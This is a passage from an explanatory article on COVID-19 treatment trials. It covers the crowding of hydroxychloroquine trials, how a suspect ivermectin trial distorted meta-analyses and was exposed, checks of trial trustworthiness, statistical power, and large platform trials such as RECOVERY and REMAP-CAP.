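The FDA revoked the authorisation on 15 June. A randomised trial with 150 patients had failed to reproduce the French result. Patients who took the drug needed a median of eight days to test negative, and those who did not needed seven. *COVID-19 therapeutics* reports that RECOVERY had also stopped enrolling patients in its hydroxychloroquine arm on 5 June after finding no reduction in deaths. The FDA also cited heart problems among its reasons. The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020)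 reports harsh criticism that the original decision had put politics ahead of science.

### How many trials

Several teams counted trials of the two drugs during 2020. Kouzy, Abi Jaoude and colleagues (2020), in *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*, searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, and left out trials that had stopped. The other counts use different databases, so the rows below do not form a single series:

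| Period or date in 2020 | Trials of the two drugs | All COVID-19 trials | Share | Count given by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | about 140 | almost 700 | about 20% | Axfors and colleagues |
| 26 April | 218 (hydroxychloroquine) | not given | not given | Besançon and colleagues |
| 8 June | 143 | 674 | 21% | Kouzy and colleagues |
| 30 October | 341 (hydroxychloroquine) | 2,462 | 14% | Lee and colleagues |

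The crowding probably began before the French study and the American authorisation. The study appeared eleven days before the end of March, and designing a trial and getting it approved takes time, so many of the first 140 teams must have chosen the drug earlier. Axfors and colleagues attribute its popularity mainly to the laboratory results, its effects on the immune system, its familiar safety record and its tablet form. Publicity may well have brought in more teams, since registrations peaked in April. Lee and colleagues report that researchers registered 241 trials of the two drugs in the first half of the year, but that only 51% had begun recruiting by 1 July.

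### What the trials found

Axfors and colleagues set out to combine every randomised trial that compared either drug with otherwise identical care. They found 146 randomised trials of the drugs as treatments, of which 83 seemed suitable. They wrote to all 83 teams, including those that had published nothing, and got usable data from 28 trials, half of them unpublished. Unpublished results matter because a meta-analysis can mislead if teams with disappointing results don't share them.

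A meta-analysis of 26 hydroxychloroquine trials with 10,012 patients found an odds ratio for death of 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.20. The odds of death are the number of patients who die divided by the number who survive. If 20 of every 100 patients die without the drug, the odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.11 gives 0.28, so almost 22 of every 100 would die with it. The confidence interval corresponds to a range from just over 20 deaths to about 23. The drug therefore probably did slight harm, and a worthwhile benefit at the doses tested is very unlikely.

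This result applies mainly to hospital patients on fairly high doses, because RECOVERY and Solidarity supplied about two-thirds of the patients. The chloroquine estimate rests on four trials with 307 patients, and its confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 21.13. An interval that wide is compatible with either a large benefit or severe harm, so it doesn't support Axfors and colleagues' conclusion that chloroquine has no benefit.

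The small trials added little to the evidence on hydroxychloroquine. The 24 trials other than RECOVERY and Solidarity had about 3,400 patients in total, fewer than RECOVERY alone. In several, nobody died, so those trials could not show whether the drug affected deaths. A Danish trial that had aimed for 1,500 participants contributed two, one on the drug and one on a placebo.

Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues corrected their analysis in *Author Correction* (2024), but the result did not change. They had given one trial the wrong name and omitted details of which form of the drugs the doses referred to. A journal had also retracted one of the trials, which had 194 patients. Without that trial, the odds ratio and its interval are the same to two decimal places.

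Fincham, Hohlfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring trial publication and research waste in COVID-19 randomised trials*, followed 192 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine as a treatment, all registered by the end of 2021. By October 2022, 135 of them (70%) had no results that the team could find. Among those with a stated target size, 44% had a target of 100 patients or fewer. With 50 patients in each group and a death rate of 20%, a drug that prevented a fifth of deaths would leave about eight deaths in one group and ten in the other, a gap small enough that chance often produces it.

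Results were also missing for other treatments. Fincham and colleagues found nearly the same share of results missing for corticosteroids (72%), which do save lives, and for vitamin D (65%), whose value remained uncertain. They searched public sources without contacting the researchers, so some of the "unpublished" trials may have contributed data to Axfors and colleagues.

In February 2021 a review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, concluded that hydroxychloroquine had little or no effect on deaths and advised against further trials. Researchers then registered eight more treatment trials of the two drugs. Those eight are hard to defend, but they are only 4% of the 192 trials. Nearly all the duplication came earlier, while the answer was still unknown.

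### Why so many teams chose the same drug

Economists use a model called an information cascade to explain how sensible people can end up herding, which here means choosing a hypothesis partly because others have chosen it. Suppose research teams choose one after another between two drugs, A and B, only one of which works. Each team has a private hint, perhaps from treating a few patients, and two-thirds of such hints point to the right drug. Each team can see earlier teams' choices but not their hints.

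Team 1 follows its hint and picks A. Team 2's hint also favours A, so it picks A too. Team 3's hint favours B, but the team can work out that Teams 1 and 2 both had hints for A. With two hints for A and one for B, it picks A. Team 4 learns nothing from Team 3's choice, because Team 3 would have picked A whatever its hint. Team 4 is therefore in the same position as Team 3 and also picks A. Every later team does the same, so a hundred teams can end up testing A because of the first two hints.

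If Team 2's hint had favoured B, Team 2 would have followed it, and the evidence would have been evenly balanced again for Team 3. The chance that two hints in a row are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance that both are right is 4/9, so the cascade settles on the wrong drug one time in five. If a hundred teams had compared their hints instead, they would almost never have chosen the wrong drug.

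The FDA's reasoning in March somewhat resembled an information cascade. The agency counted foreign guidelines and American experts' interest in the drug's favour, although these probably rested on much the same laboratory results it had already read. A doctor who took the authorisation as a further sign that the drug worked would have counted the same evidence again. The cascade model fits the trial teams less well, because they could read the laboratory papers and the French study themselves. Nobody recorded how many teams had doubts but ran trials of the drug anyway.

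A simpler explanation is that hydroxychloroquine was cheap, familiar and available to hospitals, so each team may have made a reasonable choice without copying anyone. A comparison with remdesivir, a new antiviral drug made by the American company Gilead, supports this. One early laboratory paper had reported that remdesivir and chloroquine both worked against the virus in cell cultures. Yet in June, Kouzy and colleagues found 132 randomised trials of chloroquine or hydroxychloroquine and nine of remdesivir. The laboratory evidence can't explain that difference, but access can explain much of it, because a hospital doctor could prescribe an old malaria tablet without asking a company for supplies. Hydroxychloroquine also had far more political attention, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access.

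Research teams can each make a reasonable choice of drug and still, as a group, test too few drugs. Suppose drug A has a 10% chance of working and drug B a 6% chance. Each team that wants to find a cure has the best odds if it tests A. But if a few good trials are already testing A, another one adds almost nothing to the chance that somebody finds a cure, while a trial of B raises that chance from 10% to about 15%. A team still has little reason to test B if its members' careers depend on the team's own success.

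Urgency also favours quick projects. A new drug might be more likely to work than an old one but take two years to reach patients. If the epidemic may be over by then, or a rival may have found a treatment, a team can reasonably prefer a less promising project that it can finish by the summer. Gautret and colleagues gave this kind of reason for recommending hydroxychloroquine, saying that other research, including vaccines, might also prove effective "but only in the future".

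The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the teams were copying one another, sharing their doubts and early results would have helped. If each team was choosing the best drug within reach, it would have kept choosing that drug even with better information, and spreading the trials across more drugs would have required someone to coordinate them or supply the other drugs.

### Replication and false alarms

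One trial can be wrong, and Kouzy and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping trials let researchers check each other's results. Neither RECOVERY nor Solidarity found a benefit from hydroxychloroquine, and doctors could be more confident in that result because the two trials agreed. Besançon and colleagues distinguish replication, where a team deliberately repeats a study to check it, from duplication, where teams inadvertently repeat one another's work. Most of the small hydroxychloroquine trials look more like duplication.

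Some trials also tested different uses of hydroxychloroquine. A drug that fails in hospital patients might still prevent infection or help people in the first days of illness, when the virus does more of the damage. Lee and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of four prevention trials that found a 22% lower risk with hydroxychloroquine. With two more trials, the estimate fell to 16% and was compatible with no effect. It was hard to draw any conclusion from the early-treatment trials because few participants became seriously ill. In ten such trials, only 3.6% of the 2,535 participants, or about 90 people, went to hospital.

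Lee and colleagues also argue that a trial that recruits too few patients is not a failure, because researchers can pool ten trials of 50 patients each to get data on 500. That is true if the teams measure the same outcomes and share their data. Few of the hydroxychloroquine teams had arranged this in advance, and Axfors and colleagues got replies from only 47 of the 83 teams they contacted.

Running many separate trials also makes a false positive likely. By the usual statistical standard, a trial of a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit that isn't there. With 20 independent trials, the chance of at least one false benefit is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. With the 132 randomised trials that Kouzy and colleagues counted, the chance would be about 96% if all of them finished, and we would expect about three to show a false benefit.

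A trial that wrongly finds a benefit does less harm if doctors see it alongside all the other results. One positive trial among 20 looks like a fluke. But if only six of the 20 are published, roughly the share Fincham and colleagues found, and the positive one is among them, it is much harder to dismiss. Researchers are often keener to publish positive results, which makes this more likely.

### Questions that got less attention

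Patients who join one trial are often unavailable for another. Kouzy and colleagues worked out how many people the trials recruiting only in the United States planned to enrol:

| Purpose of trials | Planned participants | In trials of the two malaria drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention (33 trials) | 100,746 | 86,950 | 86% |
| Treatment (168 trials) | 45,942 | 13,542 | 29% |
| Total | 146,688 | 100,492 | 69% |

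All the other interventions in the prevention trials had fewer than 14,000 planned places combined. Many of the planned places were never filled, so the table overstates how many people trials of the malaria drugs drew away from other research, but it does show what researchers wanted to study. Some switched to other interventions when hydroxychloroquine lost its appeal. The CROWN CORONATION trial, which planned to recruit 30,000 health workers, replaced the drug with a measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to see whether it would protect them from COVID-19.

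The French combination may have had a lasting influence on which treatments researchers tested. By June there were 40 randomised trials involving azithromycin, more than four times as many as for remdesivir, although azithromycin is an antibiotic and COVID-19 is a viral disease. By the end of 2021 there had been 192 randomised treatment trials of the malaria drugs, compared with 108 of corticosteroids, which are cheap and did reduce deaths. Corticosteroids were just as familiar and easy to get, so availability alone does not explain why the malaria drugs were tested more.

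The preference for quick and familiar projects also discourages research on questions unrelated to drugs. A doctor can test a tablet on the patients in one ward. To test masks or distancing properly, researchers may have to assign whole villages or schools to different rules, persuade officials to agree, and check whether people follow them. Little-studied human genes have a similar disadvantage, because a team may have to develop basic tools before it can test whether such a gene affects the disease.

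## Ivermectin and fabricated data in meta-analyses

Pooling small trials can make up for their size, but only if the trials took place as reported. Several meta-analyses of ivermectin, a cheap drug against parasitic worms, included a large trial with apparently fabricated data.

Ivermectin's early history resembled hydroxychloroquine's. In April 2020 researchers reported that it stopped the virus from multiplying in cell cultures, but at 50 to 100 times the equivalent of doses approved for people, according to O'Mathúna. Surgisphere's preprint that month seemed to show a large benefit in patients. Peru added the drug to its treatment guidelines in May, and other Latin American countries followed. Researchers in the region then had trouble running randomised trials, because patients did not want to risk going without the drug. Peru dropped ivermectin from its guidelines in October, a month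 before the most favourable trial appeared.

### How one false trial shifts the average

Meta-analyses of deaths often use the risk ratio, which is the risk of dying with the drug divided by the risk without it. Researchers average the logarithms of the ratios, so that a halving and a doubling of the risk count equally. They give each trial a weight:

weight = 1 / (standard error)²

The standard error measures how far chance is likely to have moved a trial's result. A trial with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight.

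Here is an invented example, in which the sound trials together show almost no effect and one fabricated trial shows a 90% reduction in deaths:

| | Risk ratio | Logarithm | Standard error | Weight | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound trials | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 44.4 | 80% |
| Fabricated trial | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.30 | 11.1 | 20% |
| All trials | 0.61 | −0.50 | 0.13 | 55.6 | 100% |

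The pooled log risk ratio is 0.8 × (−0.05) + 0.2 × (−2.30) = −0.50, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.79), so the drug appears to prevent more than a third of deaths. The sound trials alone give an interval of 0.71 to 1.27, which is compatible with no effect.

The weights in a meta-analysis don't protect against fabricated data because they are calculated from the same reported numbers as the result. A fabricated trial that reported 12 deaths among 1,000 treated patients and 120 among 1,000 controls would have the figures in the table. Doubling the reported numbers of deaths and patients would double the trial's weight.

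Many researchers use a "random-effects" model, which allows for real differences between trials by adding the same amount to each trial's variance (the square of its standard error). This makes the weights more equal. If the sound trials in the example count as one study, a common version of the model gives the fabricated trial 49% of the weight and moves the pooled ratio to 0.31, but it also widens the interval to 0.03–2.8. A reader could see that the results conflict, but not which of them to distrust.

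### The Elgazzar preprint

On 13 November 2020 Ahmed Elgazzar, an emeritus professor at Benha University in Egypt, and five colleagues posted a preprint on Research Square. They described a 600-person trial in which ivermectin cut deaths by more than 90% and also prevented infection. At the time it was the largest trial of the drug for COVID-19. About 30 other studies later cited the preprint, and the American doctor Pierre Kory referred to it when he testified before a Senate committee in December.

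Kory and his colleagues included the trial in a review that called ivermectin effective in all phases of the disease. Another review estimated that the drug reduced the risk of death by 62%. Andrew Hill, a Liverpool pharmacologist, first estimated an 83% reduction. Paul Sax, who edited the journal that published Hill's analysis, recalls in NEJM's *The Rise and Fall of Ivermectin* (2022) that the estimate had fallen to 56% by publication as more trials came in. When Hill contacted the researchers behind the largest trial, they repeatedly assured him that their data were sound. O'Mathúna reports that an author of the 62% review also corresponded with them and saw no reason to doubt the data.

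Jack Lawrence, a master's student in London, first became suspicious of the preprint's text. Most of the introduction seemed to be copied, with some words replaced by synonyms, so that "severe acute respiratory syndrome" had become "extreme intense respiratory syndrome". The authors had also linked to their data. The file was locked with the password "1234", according to Astral Codex Ten's *Ivermectin*. With help from Nick Brown, an expert on scientific fraud, and Kyle Sheldrick, a doctor in Sydney, Lawrence described his findings in Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*.

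The file contained blocks of data that repeated from one patient to the next, including the misspelling "coguh". Four patients who died had nearly identical initials and were all men aged 51, with the same symptoms, the same haemoglobin level, and the same dates of diagnosis and death. In some repeated blocks, one or two numbers differed, which is hard to explain as a copy-and-paste error. Among at least 250 measurements of ferritin, an iron-storing protein, only two or three ended in 3. If all ten final digits were equally likely, about 25 measurements should have ended in 3.

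The data also contradicted the preprint. The preprint reported four deaths among patients with mild or moderate disease who received standard care, but the data file had none. It also reported two deaths among severely ill patients on ivermectin, but the file had four. Almost half of the deaths in the file occurred before 8 June 2020, when the trial supposedly began.

Research Square withdrew the preprint on 14 July 2021, about a week after Hill's meta-analysis appeared. It later replaced the withdrawal with an expression of concern while a formal investigation went on. Elgazzar has defended the study and says the apparent problems can be explained.

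### What remained without the suspect trials

Hill offered to retract his paper, and Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) reported the plan that August. In the new version, published in January 2022, Hill, Mirchandani and Pilkington sorted the trials by risk of bias and checked patients' records where they could get them. They then removed the least trustworthy trials step by step:

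| Trials included | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All except Elgazzar | 0.62 | 0.39 to 0.99 |
| Also without trials at high risk of bias | 0.90 | 0.57 to 1.42 |
| Also without trials with some concerns | 0.96 | 0.56 to 1.66 |

Elgazzar's trial had a risk ratio of 0.08. Removing it still left an apparent benefit, which disappeared only when Hill and his co-authors also dropped the trials at high risk of bias. The team behind the 62% estimate therefore had reason to deny that its conclusion depended on Elgazzar, but much of the remaining evidence came from trials too weak to support that conclusion.

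Kory's team also recalculated its results without the Elgazzar study and said they had hardly changed. O'Mathúna found that the team had added three new studies and dropped another without saying so. One of the new studies was a prevention trial in Singapore. The team used the trial's count of people with symptoms, although its own analysis was supposed to count infections. The trial found a statistically significant difference in symptoms but not in infections.

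The original review had other faults. Its analysis of deaths included six supposedly randomised trials, one of them Elgazzar's. O'Mathúna judged that only one of the six should have been included. Of the others, two had combined ivermectin with an antibiotic, one was not randomised, and in another more than a quarter of the participants had tested negative for the virus.

*Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2022) found four randomised trials. It rated Elgazzar's as potentially fraudulent, two as having a high risk of bias, and the Singapore trial as having some concerns. Three of the trials reported laboratory-confirmed infections. Pooling them gave no significant effect (P = 0.17), and the result moved closer to no effect without Elgazzar's trial (P = 0.39) and without the next weakest trial (P = 0.67).

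In a random-effects meta-analysis, a bad trial can make a drug look more effective on average while making the evidence look less certain. In the Singapore trial, 8% of the ivermectin group developed symptoms, compared with 14.8% of a group taking vitamin C, a significant difference (P = 0.003). A weaker Egyptian trial found a much larger gap, 7.4% against 58.4%. Pooling the two trials made the result non-significant (P = 0.07) because their estimates of the benefit differed so much.

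### The worm explanation

Some favourable trials may have been honest but misleading about ivermectin's effect on COVID-19. Bitterman, Martins and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19*, proposed that the drug had saved patients from *Strongyloides*, an intestinal worm common in parts of the tropics. Doctors often treat severe COVID-19 with corticosteroids, which weaken the immune system and can let the worm multiply and spread, often fatally. Ivermectin kills the worm. Patients in the control groups could receive steroids but not ivermectin, so more of them might have died of the worm infection.

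Bitterman and colleagues tested this idea with 12 trials covering 3,901 patients, excluding trials suspected of fraud. In eight trials from places where fewer than 8.1% of people carry the worm, the risk ratio for death was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18). In four trials from places where the worm is more common, it was 0.25 (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.70). The difference between the two groups was statistically significant (P = 0.03).

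In *Response To Alexandros Contra Me On Ivermectin*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls that he considered this the most plausible explanation for some of the results on deaths. The mechanism is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. Few patients died. The trials rarely tested patients for worms, so Bitterman and colleagues had to use regional or national estimates of infection. They also could not adjust for steroid use, because several trials did not report it clearly. The trial in Colombia, where the worm was most common, gave steroids to only 3% of the ivermectin group and 6% of the controls.

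The risk ratio of 0.25 also seems too low for worms alone to explain. If ivermectin helped only people with worms, treating worms would have had to prevent three-quarters of the deaths in places where an estimated 10% to 18% of people were infected. A smaller effect is easier to believe and still falls within the confidence interval. Worms may have contributed to some favourable results, but chance could explain much of the rest.

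### Larger trials

Even the most trustworthy trials in Hill's analysis could not rule out either substantial benefit or substantial harm. Researchers needed more patients, and several large trials recruited them, including TOGETHER in Brazil, ACTIV-6 in the United States and PRINCIPLE in Britain. TOGETHER alone had 1,355 patients in its ivermectin comparison. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* sums up the later high-quality trials as suggesting little or no benefit.

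*The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a meta-analysis of 40 randomised trials, found no significant effect on deaths, recovery time or length of hospital stay. Without the trials at high risk of bias, the risk ratio for death was 0.93, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.18. The large reductions in deaths reported in early reviews are therefore very unlikely, though a small benefit is still possible. According to Critical Care Reviews' *The Last Drop*, the REMAP-CAP trial also found that ivermectin was unlikely to help hospital patients.

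Some critics still reject this conclusion. The Cato Institute's *Reconsidering Ivermectin* argues that Cochrane's review of the drug included too few trials, several of them poor. But the meta-analysis of 40 trials included more and still found no significant reduction in deaths.

### Asking for every patient's data

Lawrence, Brown, Sheldrick and two colleagues argued in Nature Medicine in 2021 that researchers combining trials should not rely on summary figures. They wanted reviewers to obtain each patient's data, the kind of data that had exposed the problems in the Elgazzar preprint. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics* describes their concern as the danger of pooling studies of uneven reliability while the public demands an answer.

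Such a requirement would be expensive and slow. Lyman and Kuderer note in a paper on cancer research, *The strengths and limitations of meta-analyses based on aggregate data* (2005), that meta-analyses of individual data can take years, considerable resources and broad international cooperation. *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), a reply to Lawrence and his co-authors in Nature Medicine, defended the usual method. Doctors in a pandemic may have to choose a treatment long before dozens of teams have agreed to share their data.

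Privacy is another obstacle to sharing patient data. The Elgazzar file listed patients' initials, ages and dates of death, which would be enough for a neighbour to recognise a real person. Teams can remove such details or make them less precise, but that also removes some of the clues that exposed the repeated records. Requiring the data could also exclude genuine trials whose ethics committees had forbidden sharing, and a careful fabricator could supply a more convincing file.

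Reviewers could reduce their work by first requesting data from the trials that most affect the result. They can find these by leaving out one trial at a time and recalculating the average. In the worked example, leaving out the fabricated trial moves the risk ratio from 0.61 to 0.95, so reviewers would know to request that trial's data. This method would not catch several smaller fabricated trials that all had results in the same direction.

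### Checking whether a trial is genuine

Reviewers routinely assess trials for risk of bias, but they assume the trial took place as described. They check, for example, whether the method of randomisation could have produced unequal groups, and a fabricated trial can pass that check if its report describes a sound method. Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2024), in *Protocol for the development of a tool (INSPECT-SR)*, cite ivermectin as a recent example of this problem and set out to create a separate test of whether reviewers can trust a trial's data.

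In *Assessing the feasibility and impact of clinical trial trustworthiness checks*, Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues (2025) applied 72 possible checks to 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. The assessors had some concerns about the authenticity of 24 trials and serious concerns about six. Removing all 30 would have left 22% of the meta-analyses with no trials, though more than half had only one to begin with. Where at least one trial remained, none of the results changed in statistical significance.

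The assessors' concerns did not match the ratings for risk of bias. The one clear association was the opposite of what would be expected, as assessors more often doubted trials that had a low or unclear risk of bias in how they concealed the next patient's treatment from recruiters. This supports having a separate check, but it does not show that the 30 trials were false. Nobody knew which trials were genuine, so the study could not measure how often the checks raised false alarms, though some probably did. One statistical test, which flagged 28% of the trials, is known to be unreliable when data are skewed, as medical measurements often are.

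Applying all 72 checks took more than three hours for 42% of the trials. The team released the finished tool, INSPECT-SR, in 2025 with 21 checks in four domains. bayesma's *INSPECT-SR*, a guide to software that automates some of the checks, lists three on retractions and other post-publication notices, five on the trial's conduct and oversight, two on its text and publication details, and eleven on its results. Reviewers rate each domain as having no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, and the worst rating becomes the overall one.

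Some checks on results need only arithmetic. For instance, if 20 patients each give a whole-number score, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Such a mistake may be innocent, and reviewers using INSPECT-SR do not have to prove misconduct to exclude a trial.

Cochrane has had a policy since 2021 of excluding potentially problematic trials, but at first it did not recommend a method for finding them. It helped develop the INSPECT-SR tool and planned to add it to its resources for reviewers. The developers submitted the tool for Cochrane's formal endorsement, and Cochrane's *INSPECT-SR* advertises a training session on it for authors, editors and staff.

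Reviewers could have spotted some problems with Elgazzar's trial without the data file. The authors had registered the trial only after finishing it, and Sheldrick noticed that some standard deviations in their tables were impossible given the ranges beside them. But the repeated patients were visible only in the file, which the authors had posted. In the feasibility study, 81% of trials failed or possibly failed the check for publicly available data. Wilkinson and colleagues are developing an extension of INSPECT-SR for when reviewers can obtain the patients' records.

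## Large platform trials and small separate trials

Fabrication spoiled a few COVID-19 trials, but many more were too small to show whether a treatment saved lives. Much of the evidence doctors could rely on came from three large platform trials: RECOVERY in Britain, WHO's Solidarity, and REMAP-CAP, which ran in intensive care units in several countries. A platform trial has one protocol and usually a shared control group, and its organisers can add or drop treatments while it runs.

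### How many patients a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose that 20% of patients die with ordinary care, and that a drug prevents a quarter of those deaths, so 15% die with it. A trial has two arms, one group of patients who receive the drug and one who don't. The number of patients needed in each arm is

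n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 902

The 1.96 comes from the usual standard for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. The second bracket reflects how much chance alone moves the two death rates. Maguire, McLean and colleagues (2020), in *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, give 906, probably because they used a slightly different version of the formula. They also give the numbers for other death rates:

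| Deaths without the drug | Patients needed in each arm to detect a 25% fall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2,005 |
| 20% | 906 |
| 30% | 540 |
| 40% | 356 |
| 50% | 247 |

Trials of very sick patients can be smaller because the same percentage fall prevents more deaths.

In a review of studies registered by early April 2020, the median randomised trial planned to enrol 134 patients, or 67 in each of two arms. If a treatment cuts the death rate from 20% to 15%, the standard error of the difference in a trial of this size is √(0.2875/67), or 6.6 percentage points. The true difference of 5 points is then only 0.76 standard errors, and significance requires 1.96, so only about 12% of such trials would find a significant difference. Even with 134 patients in each arm, only about 19% would.

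The few small trials that find a benefit will overestimate it. If 20% of the controls die in a trial with 67 patients per arm, the result is significant only when deaths on the drug fall to about 8%. The trial would report a 60% reduction for a drug that really prevents 25% of deaths.

Researchers can use fewer patients if they measure something other than death. Maguire and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial that measures improvement on a seven-level scale of patients' condition needs 342 patients per arm to detect an odds ratio of 1.5. That is still five times the 67 in the median trial.

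### Hundreds of small trials

*The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Janiaud, Axfors et al., 2020) found 683 trials registered or published in the first 100 days. The median planned enrolment was 118 people, and only 11 trials had a target above 5,000. Another 167 trials were testing the same intervention as one of those 11, and in 103 of these cases the larger trial had been registered first. The 104 smaller hydroxychloroquine trials had a combined target of 75,217 people, almost as many as the 77,000 planned for the four large ones.

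Some of these teams had probably begun planning before the larger trial appeared in a registry. But if the 82 smaller trials that tested hydroxychloroquine as a treatment had used one protocol, their combined data could have answered the question several times over. Fourteen trials of 134 patients each would provide enough people for the comparison with 906 patients per arm.

Many trials did not reach even their small targets. By July 2020, investigators had sent Janiaud and colleagues recruitment figures for 112 trials, and the median trial had enrolled 15% of its planned participants. Some trials ran out of patients because local outbreaks ended. A remdesivir trial in Wuhan stopped for this reason after enrolling 237 of a planned 453 patients, and its result was inconclusive.

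Janet Woodcock, who led the US government's work on COVID-19 treatments, said that only about 6% of trial arms would yield "actionable data", according to Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*. Applied Clinical Trials' *Where Are the Therapeutics to Combat COVID-19?* reports her similar estimate that 5% of more than 400 trials were "randomized and adequately powered". Woodcock blamed both a lack of randomisation and small trial sizes. Size was probably the bigger problem, because three-quarters of the trials in Janiaud and colleagues' count used randomisation.

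*Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* summarises a study of 200 randomised trials in the United States. In that study, 44% of the trials took place at a single centre, and the late-phase trials of common treatments had less than a 25% chance of detecting a 20% fall in deaths.

*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022) rated 30% of 194 trials informative, which is higher than Woodcock's estimate. A trial counted as informative if it did not repeat an earlier one, had a sound design and recruited successfully. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the paper checked whether a trial came close to its own recruitment target but not whether that target was large enough.

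Hutchinson and colleagues' results also show how hard it is to define duplication. Only 4% of trials matched an earlier one in phase, type of patient, treatment, comparison group and main outcome, but 82% matched one in at least the first three. Some pairs of trials differed only in whether they measured the time until death or the share of patients who died.

### How RECOVERY worked

The organisers of RECOVERY wrote its protocol in two days, according to *COVID-19 clinical trials*. They designed it for busy hospitals with few research staff. A doctor obtained a patient's consent and entered a few details on a website, which assigned the treatment at random. The patient then received the usual care, with or without the drug. Staff filled in one short follow-up form when the patient left hospital, died or had been in the trial for 28 days.

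Such a short form shows whether fewer patients died, but little about how a drug worked or its milder side effects. It also allowed hospitals that could never have run their own trial to take part. British health authorities and doctors' leaders strongly backed RECOVERY, and it enrolled more than 12,000 patients at 176 hospitals in just over four months. The average was about 68 patients per hospital, almost exactly the size of one arm in the median separate trial. If each hospital had run its own study with those patients, hardly any of the studies would have produced a useful answer.

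Sharing a control group also saves patients. Suppose that researchers want to test four drugs, each with the same power as a trial with 906 patients per arm:

| Design | Patients on each drug | Controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate trials | 906 | 906 in each trial | 7,248 |
| One trial with equal arms | 906 | 906 | 4,530 |
| One trial with twice as many controls | 680 | 1,360 | 4,080 |

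The last design needs the fewest patients because every additional control improves all four comparisons at once. RECOVERY's hydroxychloroquine comparison had roughly this ratio, with 1,561 patients on the drug and 3,155 controls. But comparisons that share controls are not independent. If the controls happen to do unusually badly, all four drugs will look better than they are.

The organisers could add a drug without recruiting new hospitals or designing new forms. When they had an answer about a drug, they closed its arm and offered the next patients something else. They did this with hydroxychloroquine in June 2020 and soon afterwards with lopinavir–ritonavir, an HIV treatment that also showed no benefit. Meanwhile the trial was testing azithromycin, convalescent plasma and the arthritis drug tocilizumab. By December 2021 it had enrolled more than 45,000 people.

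RECOVERY's most important early result was that dexamethasone reduced deaths. Managed Healthcare Executive's *COVID-19 Trials Too Small to Give Clear Answers* reports that the drug helped patients on ventilators. Doctors could not be sure of this beforehand, because a steroid that calms a harmful immune reaction in the lungs may also weaken the body's defence against the virus.

Adding and dropping arms makes the analysis harder. Care improved during 2020, partly because of dexamethasone, so patients who received a new drug in the autumn would probably have done better than controls from April even if the drug was useless. Researchers therefore have to compare each drug's recipients with patients who joined the trial during the same period and could have been assigned that drug.

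### Solidarity and REMAP-CAP

Solidarity and RECOVERY both grew out of international planning through WHO. Like RECOVERY, Solidarity had a simple design. It had enrolled more than 9,000 patients in 30 countries when *COVID-19 clinical trials* described it. It tested remdesivir and interferon as well as hydroxychloroquine and lopinavir–ritonavir. Some countries added studies that collected more detail on safety and laboratory results.

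The French-led DisCoVeRy trial planned to enrol 3,200 patients. Janiaud and colleagues report that by 17 June 2020 it had recruited 758 in France and one in the rest of Europe. So a common protocol and a well-known sponsor were not enough to bring in patients from other countries.

REMAP-CAP began before the pandemic as a platform trial for community-acquired pneumonia, the kind people catch outside hospital. Its investigators already had hospitals, staff and a protocol for severe lung infections, so they could add COVID-19 treatments without starting a new trial. They could also randomly assign the same patient to more than one kind of treatment, such as an antiviral and a drug that acts on the immune system.

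The trial used adaptive randomisation, in which the chance of receiving each treatment changes as results come in. If one drug seems to be doing better, more of the next patients receive it. This may benefit people in the trial, but it can mislead anyone who simply adds up the results. Here is an invented trial of a useless drug, in which death rates fall over time for everyone:

| | Patients on the drug | Deaths | Controls | Deaths |
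|---|---|---|---|---|
| First months | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Later months | 150 | 30 (20%) | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| Total | 250 | 70 (28%) | 150 | 50 (33%) |

If more of a drug's patients join a trial after care has improved, the totals can favour the drug even when it made no difference before or after the improvement. Analysts can avoid this mistake by comparing patients within each period. Shifting patients towards the treatment that appears to work best can also delay a firm answer, because a smaller control group makes the comparison less precise.

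REMAP-CAP's best-known COVID-19 result concerned two arthritis drugs, tocilizumab and sarilumab. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Treatments for COVID-19* reports that they seemed to reduce the risk of death by 24% when patients received them within a day of entering intensive care, and that the National Health Service changed its guidance in January 2021.

A large platform can still contain a small comparison. The patient numbers and death rates below come from Axfors and colleagues, whose pooled analysis found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine. The last column applies the earlier power calculation, treating each trial's overall death rate as the rate without the drug:

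| Trial | Patients on hydroxychloroquine | Controls | Deaths in both groups combined | Chance of detecting a 25% fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
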